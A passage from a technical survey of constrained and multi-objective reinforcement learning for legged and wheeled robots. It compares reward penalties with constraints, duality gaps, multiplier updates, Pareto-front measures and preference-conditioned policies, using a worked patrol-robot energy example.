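A constraint can also be wrong for the situation. The limits on walking style, such as keeping the body level, normally applied only on flat ground. When they applied everywhere, success fell to 34%, because a robot can't climb a high platform without tilting. *SoloParkour* (2024), from the same laboratory, used CaT again, and Solo-12 climbed obstacles one and a half times its own height. The paper reports that constraints were easier to tune than penalties and crucial for safe transfer to the real robot.

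### Replacing most of the reward

Kim and colleagues wanted to improve on earlier walking controllers, which had between 6 and 14 reward terms, each with its own weight. They kept only three, for following speed commands, keeping torque low and issuing smooth commands. They turned everything else into 11 constraints, including limits on the range of the joints, the gait, how far the feet could slip and how high they had to lift.

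They then trained controllers for seven simulated robots, from an 11-kilogram quadruped to a 135-kilogram two-legged robot. The only reward weight they changed between robots was the one on torque. They also adjusted some limits to fit each robot's size, but a limit such as "lift the feet at least 7 centimetres" has an obvious meaning, and the limits on torque and joint speed come from the robot's data sheet. During 25 minutes of outdoor walking, a real quadruped named Raibo exceeded its joint angle limits 0.7% of the time and its torque limits 0.2% of the time, well below the 2.5% allowed.

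They also took a controller design with 12 reward terms, which they had tuned for Raibo, and applied it unchanged to ANYmal C, a robot twice as heavy. ANYmal C followed commands poorly and its hips moved oddly. The design with constraints transferred well. In a smaller demonstration, they tried to stop a simulated robot from bumping its body, slipping and using the wrong gait. Adjusting the reward weights took nine rounds, and fixing the gait made the slipping slightly worse. Using constraints took three rounds, one for each problem. The same people designed and tuned both versions, so the counts are only illustrative.

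Kim and colleagues kept energy use in the reward because they wanted to minimize torque rather than keep it below a set level. When they doubled the torque weight, the robot used less torque and still met every constraint.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further by setting the reward to zero and describing the whole task as constraints. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from a random pose. The constraints required each leg to end within 0.001 radians and 1 millimetre of its target, and the robot to end up level without falling over, touching the floor with its body, or swinging its hips faster than 2 radians per second. With no reward in the Lagrangian, the multipliers are the only weights, and they determine what the robot works on.

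The multiplier for falling over stopped rising early, once the robot had learned not to fall. The multiplier for being level rose and later decreased. Those for the final pose, floor contact and swinging legs kept growing because the robot never quite met these constraints. If something must never happen, the robot can only meet the constraint exactly or violate it, so the multiplier can rise but won't decrease.

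The policy stood the real robot up from all 19 starting poses the team tried. None of five hand-written rewards had achieved this in simulation, though Ishihara and colleagues don't rule out that another could. Adding the limit on swinging reduced the fastest hip movement in simulation from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second. Two other algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and CaT, failed to learn the task. Both also failed on a simple pendulum when the constraint applied only to the final step. CaT works by reducing future reward, and almost none remains at that point.

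Constraints alone suit a task such as standing up, which is finished once the robot is upright, but Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that they don't suit one such as walking as fast as possible. If the patrol robot had to drive at 0.5 metres per second or more on at most 60 watts, every speed from 0.5 to 1 metre per second would satisfy both constraints, and the agent would have no incentive to choose one speed over another.

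## Can the right penalty always replace a constraint?

For the patrol robot, a penalty weight of 0.0125 produces the same policy as a 60-watt limit. A constraint can be a convenient way to find such a weight, but not every constraint has an equivalent one. In theory, if the policy may act at random, there is nearly always a weight at which the best policy within the limit also scores highest under the penalty. But other policies can tie with it, including some that break the limit, and without randomness there may be no such weight.

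### Why a suitable weight usually exists

The argument for penalties starts by describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. If pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, then

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)(p₀(s, a) + γp₁(s, a) + γ²p₂(s, a) + …)

is the share of discounted time that the agent spends on that combination. The return is the sum of reward × ρ over all combinations, divided by 1 − γ. The expected cost is the same sum with costs in place of rewards.

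Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to decide which of two policies to follow. Its ρ is the average of theirs, so its return and cost are halfway between theirs. A single policy can achieve the same return and cost without the coin by choosing the actions in each state in proportion to the averaged ρ. With a biased coin, the same argument covers every other point on the straight line between the two pairs of cost and return, so the set of achievable pairs is convex.

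On a graph with cost along the bottom and return up the side, the upper edge of a convex set gets steadily less steep. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the set without cutting into it. The line's slope is the extra return from one more unit of cost at that point, which is the penalty weight that matches the limit.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, turned this into a theorem. For a given multiplier λ, let D(λ) be the highest value that any policy gives the Lagrangian, J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). D(λ) is never below the best return within the limit, because the second term can only add to the score of a policy that keeps within it. The difference between the lowest D(λ) and the best return within the limit is the duality gap. For the patrol robot,

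D(λ) = 1/(160λ) + 40λ

as long as λ is at least 0.00625, where the top speed stops mattering. The lowest value is 1, at a λ of 0.0125, and the fastest speed within the limit is 1 metre per second, so the gap is zero. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero in every CMDP with bounded rewards and costs, if policies may act at random and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

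The second condition would fail if the patrol robot's limit were exactly 20 watts, because the robot could meet it only by standing still, and no policy could use less. No penalty weight w would then be large enough to enforce the limit, because the best speed under the penalty, 1/(80w), is always above zero.

Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and limits "trace the same Pareto front", but add that a limit is often much simpler to specify.

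### Ties at the right weight

Suppose the patrol robot's motor has only two settings, off and full speed. The robot can average 60 watts by driving a quarter of the time, which gives an average speed of 0.5 metres per second. Driving all the time scores highest if the penalty weight is below 0.0125, and standing still scores highest if it is above. At exactly 0.0125, both score −0.25 per second, and so does every mixture of the two. The theorem still holds, but an agent trained with the right weight may drive constantly and draw 180 watts.

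Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues proved in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that every solution of a constrained problem is among the policies that score highest under the best penalty weights. Some of those policies may not solve the problem, but if only one policy scores highest, it must be the solution. This applies to the original patrol robot, because each weight gives a single best speed.

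Ties are probably widespread. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, a problem without constraints always has a best policy without randomness, but constrained problems often have randomised solutions. If all the solutions are randomised, some policy without randomness must tie with them under the right penalty, but it either breaks a limit or earns less. The solution may need very little randomness. For one class of continuous-time problems with N constraints, *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) shows that a mixture of N + 1 policies is enough. The robot with the on/off motor has one constraint and mixes two policies.

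Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a monitoring problem. An agent moves between a base, R₀, and two regions, R₁ and R₂. From the base it must go to one of the regions at the next step. From a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

An agent can solve the problem by choosing each move with a fair coin flip. It then spends a third of its time in each place, and no policy can spend more time at the base because the two regions together require two thirds. A deterministic rule that depends only on the agent's current location can't work, because it would always leave the base for the same region.

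To replace the two constraints with weights, a designer can give the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂.

| λ₁ and λ₂ | Highest-scoring behaviour | Share of time in R₀, R₁ and R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | Alternate between R₀ and R₁ | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | Return to R₀ at every chance | 50%, with the rest split in any way |
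| 1.1 and 0.9 | Stay in R₁ | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| 1 and 1 | Anything | Any possible shares |

None of the first three pairs of weights produces a policy that meets both requirements. The right weights are 1 and 1, and the duality gap is zero. But with these weights the agent earns 1 per step whatever it does, so it can't learn how to behave from the reward.

A different reward would not make the coin flip the only best policy either. Any reward that depends only on the current state and action has at least one best policy without randomness, and in this problem every policy without randomness breaks a constraint. Constrained problems have therefore become a standard challenge to the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising a single reward can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that these problems can violate independence, a condition that preferences must satisfy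 for a single reward to represent them.

The patrol robot with continuous speeds illustrates the violation. Suppose its owner wants average power to be at most 60 watts and can choose between a policy that draws 50 watts at 0.87 metres per second and one that draws 70 watts at 1.12. The owner has to choose the first. Now suppose the robot stands still on half of its missions under either policy. The averages fall to 35 and 45 watts, both within the limit, so the owner chooses the faster policy. A single reward can't reproduce this reversal, because adding the same idle missions to both options never changes which has the higher expected return.

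### Limits that no weight can reach

In the monitoring problem, the right weights at least exist. They may not when the agent has to settle on one option and can't mix several. Ramirez and colleagues give a simple example with a single number x between 0 and π/2. The aim is to

minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε

where the limit ε is between 0 and 1. Here cos x could stand for the error on a task and sin x for the energy used. As x rises, the error falls and the energy rises, so the best choice is the largest x the limit allows. If ε is 0.6, that is about 0.64, where the error is 0.8.

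The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x for some weight c. Its second derivative, −cos x − c·sin x, is negative, so the curve is an arch and its lowest point is always at one of the ends. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. When c is below 1, the lowest point is x = π/2, where the energy is 1 and breaks the limit. When c is above 1, the lowest point is x = 0, where the energy is 0 and the error is 1. When c = 1, the two ends tie, and every point between them is worse.

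Using the true Lagrange multiplier as the weight doesn't help. For an ε of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.75, and the penalised total at the correct x is 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25. This is the highest total anywhere on the interval, so the solution to the constrained problem is the worst choice under the penalty.

If the agent could randomise, it could choose π/2 60% of the time and 0 otherwise. It would then use 0.6 units of energy on average, with an average error of 0.4, half that of the best single x. Randomising would remove the duality gap and turn the example into another tie, at a weight of 1. But a designer can't always mix options like this, because some choices, such as the size of a motor, allow only one value.

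A penalty on the excess alone, like the one in P3O, does solve the example. With ε at 0.6, the expression

cos x + κ·max(0, sin x − 0.6)

is lowest at exactly the right x for any κ above 2. However, this penalty contains the limit. Ramirez and colleagues count such methods as constrained optimisation and direct their criticism only at fixed weights on the cost itself.

The ordinary multiplier update also fails on this example, either oscillating around the solution or getting stuck at one end. When Ramirez and colleagues added a strong proportional term, as Stooke and colleagues did for robots, the update found the correct x at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. Including a limit in the problem therefore doesn't guarantee that a given algorithm will find the solution.

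Ramirez and colleagues note that checking for a dent in the trade-off would require knowing the curve near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first. The three gaits that Fu and colleagues found for the simulated A1 allow a rough check after training. Going from a standstill to the walk gains about 0.033 metres per second for each watt of mechanical power. Going from the walk to the trot gains 0.021 per extra watt, and going from the trot to the bounce gains 0.005. Because the gain shrinks each time, each gait is the best of the three for some range of penalty weights, so there is no dent among them. For the climbing robot that Li and colleagues trained, success dropped suddenly at the highest energy weight. This could mean that raising the weight made the robot's behaviour skip over a dent, though it could also be chance.

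### Policies that cannot randomise freely

The theorem of Paternain and colleagues covers every possible randomised policy, while a real agent has a neural network of limited size. They therefore proved a second result for networks that can match any distribution of actions to within an error of ε. If there is one constraint, and rewards and costs are at most 1, the loss is no more than

(1 + λ)ε / (1 − γ)

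where λ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With γ at 0.99, ε at 0.01 and λ at 1, the loss is at most 2, out of a largest possible return of 100.

They tested this in a small grid world where the shortest route to a goal crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they grouped neighbouring squares and made the policy treat each group as one place, the duality gap grew. With very coarse groups, the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

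Most policy networks in robotics don't satisfy the condition, however large they are. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the network usually outputs only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its spread. The distribution is normally a bell curve, which has only one peak. If a robot must split its visits equally between a region on its left and one on its right, a bell curve centred between them will mostly send it to the space in the middle.

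Noise in the environment can sometimes make a randomised policy unnecessary. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) studied policies that always take the same action in the same state. When states and actions are finite in number, such policies can fall short of the best randomised one. But Rozada and colleagues proved that they are good enough, with no duality gap, if the states are continuous and noise gives every exact state a probability of zero. They consider this realistic for physical systems, which are rarely free of disturbances.

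For example, if small disturbances made the last digits of the patrol robot's position unpredictable, the version with the on/off motor could drive whenever those digits were between 00 and 24, and so drive a quarter of the time without choosing at random. But a neural network is unlikely to learn such a rule, because its output usually changes smoothly with its input. A zero gap doesn't prevent ties either, so Rozada and colleagues add a small penalty on large actions and a squared term in the multiplier. These additions make their algorithm settle on one policy, but they slightly change the problem it solves.

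The guarantee can also fail when the limit must hold in the worst case across a range of environments, such as floors with different amounts of friction. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which this uncertainty produces a duality gap, and the gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single environment. The worst environment can differ between policies, so mixing two policies no longer averages their scores.

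### Updating the multiplier during operation

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues deal with ties by continuing to adjust the multiplier after training. They add it to the state, so the policy chooses each action based on both the situation and the current multiplier. In training, they draw multipliers at random and reward the agent with the weighted sum that each one defines. The agent learns the best behaviour for every multiplier, and any standard algorithm can do the training. In operation, the network stays fixed, but the multiplier is still updated in the usual way.

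The table applies this to the patrol robot with the on/off motor, updating the multiplier once a minute with a step size of 0.0001.

| Minute | Multiplier | Motor | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Full speed | 180 W |
| 2 | 0.012 | Full speed | 180 W |
| 3 | 0.024 | Off | 20 W |
| 4 | 0.020 | Off | 20 W |
| 5 | 0.016 | Off | 20 W |
| 6 | 0.012 | Full speed | 180 W |

From the third minute, the robot repeats a cycle of three minutes off and one minute on. Over each cycle it averages exactly 60 watts and 0.5 metres per second, the best possible result, although neither behaviour is a solution by itself. While the multiplier is above zero, it equals the step size times the total excess so far, so the robot rests when it has used too much energy.

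The theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues guarantees that, in the long run, the average of every constrained quantity meets its limit with probability 1 and the expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible. Here η is the step size and B is the most the cost can differ from the limit at any step. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, that the trained policy is the best one for each multiplier, and that the average measured in each period is an unbiased estimate of the long-run average. An appendix relaxes the last assumption but allows a somewhat larger loss of reward.

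These guarantees do not cover a single mission. The robot in the table still averages 62.7 watts over its first hour because of its first two minutes. The bound on lost reward can also be very loose. With B at 120 watts, it allows a loss of 0.72 metres per second, more than the robot's best average speed. A step size 100 times smaller would cut the permitted loss to 0.007 metres per second, but the robot would then drive at full speed for the first hour and three quarters. Starting the multiplier near its expected value would avoid most of this full-speed driving.

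In the three-place monitoring problem, the trained agent switched between always staying in R₁ and always leaving it, and over time it spent the required third of its steps there. A harder version required the agent to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a continuous space. The policy used a bell curve, which can't represent a choice between distant regions, but the changing multipliers sent the agent to each region in turn. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four requirements.

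Ordinary training with a multiplier produces similar swings, so stopping it at an arbitrary point can leave a policy that breaks the limit. It also reacts more slowly, because the network must relearn its behaviour each time the weights change. In the monitoring problem, the multiplier for R₁ passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about round 390,000. Another option is to save policies throughout training and pick one at random each time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider storing them all impractical, and averaging the networks' parameters does not average the policies.

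Later work extends the method to teams of agents. *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (2024) uses changing multipliers to divide tasks among them. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), each agent keeps its own copy of the multipliers, and the copies provably stay close together.

In *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026) used the method to save energy in a simulated mobile phone network. Their agent switched off some of seven cells when demand was low. The constraint limited the average share of users who lost coverage or received less than 80% of the data they needed. Every simulated day, the system measured that share and updated the multiplier.

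Ko and colleagues trained the agent with 100 users and then tested it with fewer, allowing 5% of users to have poor service. The table compares updating the multiplier with leaving it at the value learned in training. Savings are relative to keeping every cell on.

| Users | Energy saved, multiplier updated | Energy saved, multiplier fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| 75 | 40.7% | 34.8% |

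With the fixed multiplier, fewer than 1.6% of users had poor service, so the network was using energy to provide better service than its owner required. Updating the multiplier let the network use most of the 5% allowance for users with poor service. Ko and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in how often cells switched on and off, which matters for wear, even though changing the policy's input might have caused one.

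The agent has to practise with the multipliers it will face later, so training took more care than the theorem suggests. When Ko and colleagues drew the multipliers from a wide range, the agent saved 7 to 9 percentage points less energy than agents trained for one limit each. With a narrow range, it could not meet some limits. They solved this by choosing service levels evenly and learning which multiplier produced each one, which brought the savings to within about 0.3 percentage points of those of the specialised agents.

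The network also adapted slowly, typically taking 18 or 19 simulated days to get back to its target after the number of users changed. With 125 or 150 users, even keeping every cell on couldn't meet the 5% limit, so the theorem's assumption that a feasible policy exists no longer held. The multiplier rose to the highest value the system allowed and stayed there, while 11% of users had poor service with 125 users and 28% with 150.

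## Can the choice of trade-off be left until after training?

A penalty weight or a limit normally fixes the trade-off before training starts. If the patrol robot's owner later wants a slower patrol that uses less energy, someone has to change the weight or limit and retrain the agent. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead prepares the agent for many trade-offs, so the owner can pick one after training, while the robot is working.

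### From one reward to several

The reward and the return each become a list with one entry per objective. For the patrol robot, the two entries could be its speed and the power it saves compared with the 180 watts it draws at top speed. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Driving steadily at 1 metre per second dominates alternating between sprints and rests, which draws the same 60 watts but averages 0.71 metres per second. No steady speed dominates another, because going faster always takes more power. Every steady speed from 0 to 2 metres per second is therefore on the Pareto front.

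Most algorithms find the front by turning the list back into a single number, a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1, and training for many different sets of weights. Weighted sums miss any dents in the front, as fixed penalties do. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) describes the fronts of continuous robot control tasks as typically free of dents, so this may matter little in practice.

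Equal changes in a weight can also produce unequal changes in behavior. Suppose the patrol robot's score is w times its speed minus (1 − w) times its power, with power measured in units of 60 watts. The best speed is then 0.75w/(1 − w), capped at the robot's top speed.

| Weight on speed | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 m/s | 22.5 W |
| 0.5 | 0.75 m/s | 42.5 W |
| 0.75 | 2 m/s | 180 W |

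Every setting above 0.73 gives top speed, so more than a quarter of the dial does nothing.

### How to score a front

Researchers compare fronts mainly by hypervolume, which is an area when there are two objectives. They choose a reference point that is worse than any useful policy, then measure the region between that point and the policies found. For the patrol robot, for example, the reference point could be 0 metres per second and 180 watts, and training could have produced three policies.

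| Speed | Power saved | Area added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 150 W | 0.5 × 150 = 75 |
| 1 m/s | 120 W | 0.5 × 120 = 60 |
| 1.5 m/s | 70 W | 0.5 × 70 = 35 |

The hypervolume is 170, while that of the complete front would be 213. The sprint-and-rest policy would not increase the hypervolume, because its rectangle lies inside the area the steady policies already cover.

The result depends heavily on the reference point. A single policy that always drives at top speed scores 0 here, because it saves no power. If the reference point is moved to 1,000 watts, that policy scores 2 × 820 = 1,640, and the three policies together score 1,400.

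Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring policies. For N policies, it is

sparsity = (sum of squared gaps between neighbours, over all objectives) / (N − 1)

and lower is better. The speed gaps in the example are 0.5 and 0.5, and the power gaps are 30 and 50, so the sparsity is (0.25 + 0.25 + 900 + 2,500)/2, or about 1,700. Nearly all of that comes from power, simply because watts are small units. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this by rescaling every objective to run from 0 to 1.

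Low sparsity can also be a sign of failure. Three nearly identical policies at 0.99, 1 and 1.01 metres per second would have a sparsity of 0.64, far better than 1,700, but a hypervolume of only 122. *LEMUR* (2026) warns about this case and recommends reading the two scores together.

Even together, these measures don't show whether changing the weights changes the agent's behaviour as intended. A patrol robot that ignored its weights and picked a speed at random for each mission would eventually cover the whole front and achieve an excellent hypervolume. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a rank correlation to check whether the return on each objective rises with its weight. A value of 1 means that raising the weight always raises the return, and the random robot would score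 about 0.

### Many policies

The simplest way to obtain a front is to train a separate policy for each set of weights, but this soon takes too much computation. Evolutionary methods need less because they keep a population of policies and improve the most promising ones. The best-known example, published by Xu and colleagues in 2020, fits a model that predicts how much each policy would improve under different weights, then trains the most useful combinations of policy and weights.

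In *PA2D-MORL*, Hu and Luo (2024) replaced the predictions with a calculation. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy improves that objective fastest. Their method finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If a policy has two parameters and the gradients are (2, 0) for speed and (0, 1) for energy, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the average is (0.4, 0.8). A small step in that direction improves both objectives by the same amount. When no direction improves every objective, the average is zero. Later in training, the method also finds the widest gaps in the front and trains the policies on either side towards each other.

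Hu and Luo tested this on seven simulated tasks, most of which traded off forward speed against energy, with six runs each. Average hypervolume was higher than with the prediction-based method on all seven, but the gain varied from 0.1% for a two-legged cheetah to 18% for a walking robot and 24% for a swimmer.

Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, start from agents that have already been trained for one objective each, such as a fast one and a thrifty one. Their method finds a gap in the front and chooses weights that point to the middle of it. It then mixes the specialists' recorded experience in those proportions and trains a new policy to imitate the better actions. The importance of each recorded action is

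exp((w₁A₁ + w₂A₂)/β)

up to a cap, where A₁ and A₂ are its advantages for the two objectives over what the new policy would do, and β is a constant. With β at 0.5, an action with a combined advantage of 0.5 counts 2.7 times as much as one with no advantage.

On a one-legged hopper, the extraction needed only about 100 further simulation steps to reach a hypervolume that took an evolutionary method about 100,000 steps, starting from the same specialists. These counts exclude the 4 million steps used to train the specialists. With equal total budgets, the extracted fronts had 47% to 82% of the hypervolume of the best method trained from scratch on each of five tasks. Thakar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't discover behaviour missing from the recordings. It may also fail when the specialists move in very different ways, since a blend of walking and crawling may be useless.

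### One policy with a dial

A single policy network can cover the whole front if it receives the weights as an extra input. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a set of weights at random. A second network estimates the return on each objective separately, and the program uses the weights to combine these estimates into the single signal that trains the policy. After training, the operator changes the behaviour by entering new weights.

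Alegre and colleagues, at Disney Research, trained such a policy to make characters follow recorded human movements. One of its seven objectives was smoothness, which combined low torques with gradual commands. Training took about five days on one graphics processor and progressed more slowly than training with fixed weights, because the network had to learn many behaviours at once. After training, raising the smoothness weight on a real two-legged robot with 20 joints reduced jitter that had not appeared in simulation. Finding weights for a double pirouette took about a day of experiments on the robot, whereas with fixed weights each new guess would have required another training run.

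In *MO-Playground*, Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) cut training time by running thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. They also used a hypernetwork, a network that takes the trade-off weights and outputs all the parameters of a smaller policy network. On five simulated robots, their method needed between 53 seconds and 8.4 minutes to match the final hypervolume of the weakest of three methods. An older hypernetwork method needed between 74 minutes and 7 hours. The method from *AMOR*, run on the same computer, was faster on the simplest robot and up to 19 times slower on the others.

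They then trained a simulated BRUCE, a small humanoid, on six objectives in about 2 hours and 11 minutes. The objectives included energy efficiency, smoothness, swinging the arms and keeping them rigid. Policies that swung their arms walked faster and more efficiently than those that didn't, although nobody had built this link into the rewards. A designer who had fixed the weights in advance might have penalised arm movement as a waste of energy.

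Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on 1.8 million recorded demonstrations from six simulated tasks. The policy learned first from good and bad runs together, then from the best ones only. To test whether it could fill in missing trade-offs, they removed certain ranges of weights, which made up 30% of the data. Across 36 comparisons with earlier work, the policy improved hypervolume by a median of 1% and sparsity by a median of 29%, so the gain was mostly a more even front rather than better policies.

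Their results also show why hypervolume alone isn't enough. On the missing weights for a walking robot, the pretrained policy and a new policy trained briefly on those weights had similar hypervolumes, 4.87 million and 4.80 million. But on a 0-to-1 measure of how well behaviour matched the requested weights, the pretrained policy scored 0.99 and the new one 0.17. Yang and colleagues also trained a model on five of the six tasks and adapted it to the sixth with 1,000 training steps, which worked better than training from scratch.

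### Asking for a limit instead of a weight

A policy can take the required limit as its input instead of a weight, which is easier for owners because they usually think in watts. The patrol robot's owner would then enter 60 watts and get 1 metre per second, without needing to know that the corresponding weight is 0.57. Bohez and colleagues trained a four-legged robot this way, with a minimum speed as the input.

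*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a policy of this kind that adapts to cost limits it never trained on. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learned one from recorded data, and its actual costs closely followed the requested limits. A simpler policy, which imitated the recordings with the limit added to its state, worked for limits within the range of the data. When the limit was above any recorded cost, it either incurred far higher costs or lost much of its reward. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty whose weight adjusts during training, like a Lagrange multiplier.

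Ko and colleagues combined the two kinds of dial in their phone network. The operator chose a service level, and the system looked up the matching multiplier.

### Tests on real robots

The most informative hardware test for energy so far is in *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one policy for a Unitree Go2 robot, with weights on three objectives: following commands (tracking), keeping the body steady (stability) and efficiency. Efficiency meant low squared torques, low joint accelerations and gradual changes in the policy's own commands. Other requirements, such as using all four feet, had fixed weights in the reward. In simulation, the robot fell in 6% of difficult tests with this arrangement, and in up to 21.8% with alternatives such as making these other requirements a fourth objective.

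On the real robot, they compared equal weights with three settings that put 0.8 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others. They ran five trials with each set of weights. The table gives energy per metre, then average position error.

| Setting | Recorded route | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 125 J / 0.53 m | 181 J / 1.59 m | 130 J / 0.88 m |
| Efficiency | 102 J / 0.62 m | 126 J / 1.64 m | 115 J / 1.24 m |
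| Stability | 132 J / 0.54 m | 209 J / 0.92 m | 136 J / 0.93 m |
| Tracking | 170 J / 0.41 m | 289 J / 1.19 m | 147 J / 0.54 m |

The efficiency setting used the least energy at every pace. On the recorded route, where every setting received the same commands, it used 18% less energy than the balanced setting, but its position error was 17% larger. At the fast pace it saved 30% with hardly any more position error, but the error in the robot's speed rose from 0.44 to 0.74 metres per second.

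The tracking setting was less reliable. At the fast pace, the stability setting used 28% less energy, stayed closer to the intended position and tilted less. Tracking was better only at matching the commanded speed, so an operator who turned it up to keep the robot on its route would have made the robot stray further. In simulation, 33 of 100 settings were dominated, meaning that another setting did at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The correlation between weights and returns was still high, at 0.84. The robot fell in 7.5% of runs, mostly near the extreme settings.

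A flexible policy need not be worse than a specialised one. Mousa and colleagues trained the same kind of network for efficiency alone, and it scored lower on efficiency than the flexible policy did when set to efficiency. It also took about four times as long to learn to stay upright as a network trained for tracking, because saving effort gives a robot little reason to learn to walk. The flexible policy could learn to walk under the tracking weights and then learn to save effort.

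In *PCHC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar dial for a humanoid that gets up after a fall, and they report trying it both in simulation and on a real robot. Turning the dial from saving energy to resisting pushes raised average energy use from 463 to 666 joules and the success rate from 62% to 97%. At the middle setting, the humanoid used less energy than with an existing fixed-weight controller (518 joules against 550) and succeeded more often (76% against 69%). In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), a humanoid went through 21 settings, ranging from obeying commands to yielding to pushes, without falling.

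### When the battery runs low

Suppose the patrol robot starts a five-hour shift with 300 watt-hours in its battery, enough for 60 watts throughout. Soft ground raises its consumption to 90 watts for the first two hours, leaving 120 watt-hours for the last three, enough for 40 watts. If the ground is firm again, the operator can slow the robot to 0.71 metres per second, and it will finish the shift. With a policy trained with one fixed weight, the robot would continue at 1 metre per second and run out of charge an hour early.

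But the front only shows the trade-offs under training conditions. On the soft ground, every setting would have used more power than the operator expected. Even a policy that takes a limit as input will exceed that limit under a heavier load, unless it can sense the load and was trained with similar ones. Somebody still has to watch the battery and correct the setting.

A program could do this. For example, the multiplier update of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues raises the weight whenever consumption has been too high. Alegre and colleagues trained a second policy to choose the weights from moment to moment, so that a simulated humanoid would move more like the recordings. The humanoid's average joint error fell from 10.0 degrees with equal weights to 9.6.

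Researchers, including Yang and colleagues, often justify this work with the example of a draining battery, but none of these robot experiments tested one. Mousa and colleagues kept the weights fixed throughout each trial. Alegre and colleagues changed them during the real robot's pirouette, to build up speed at the start and smooth the finish, which at least shows that a policy can tolerate a change mid-movement.

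### Too many choices

An owner can choose a point on a curve when there are two objectives, but with more, the front becomes hard to search and rules out fewer policies. If two policies' scores were random and independent, the chance that a given one dominated the other would be 1 in 4 with two objectives and 1 in 128 with seven. Alegre and colleagues sampled 8,192 sets of weights for their seven objectives, and none of the resulting policies dominated another. The front therefore eliminated none of them, and the person tuning the robot had to judge the movements by eye and ear.

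Coverage of the possible trade-offs also gets sparser as objectives are added. Yang and colleagues point out that 100 values for each of n objectives make 100ⁿ combinations, which is 10,000 for two objectives and a trillion for six. Janwani and colleagues plotted 30,720 policies for their humanoid, which is roughly equivalent to trying eight values for each of five weights, with the sixth fixed because the weights add up to 1. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compresses many rewards into fewer. Mousa and colleagues did something similar by hand when they grouped eight reward terms into three objectives.

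Most of the benchmark results also rely on a weak measure of energy. Hu and Luo define efficiency as minus the sum of the squared actions, plus constants. The actions in their tasks are joint torques. Squared torque leaves out mechanical power, so a front that looks better by this measure could be worse in joules, particularly at high speed. Mousa and colleagues also trained with squared torque, but then compared energy per metre on the robot.

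## Can an agent save energy only where the task does not suffer?

Under strict priority, an agent picks the policy that uses the least energy among those that do the main task best. No saving can make up for a loss on the task, so nobody has to choose a weight, a limit or a setting on a dial. The saving depends on how many policies tie for best at the task. If the patrol robot's reward is its speed, only 2 metres per second is best, and the robot draws 180 watts at that speed. If the reward stops rising at 1 metre per second, every speed from 1 to 2 ties, so the robot picks the slowest and draws 60 watts.

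### Ranked objectives

Researchers call such a ranking lexicographic, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only for words that share the first. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) write in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* that it is most useful when a problem has several best solutions and a fixed second criterion can decide between them. Their example is a hungry donkey between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, somebody may steal the other. They stop counting food once the donkey has eaten enough to survive, so many policies that keep it alive tie on food, and the best of these is the one that loses the fewest plates.

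Exact ties are rare when an agent estimates returns from noisy experience, so later definitions include tolerances. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, start with the set Π₀ of all policies and narrow it once for each objective:

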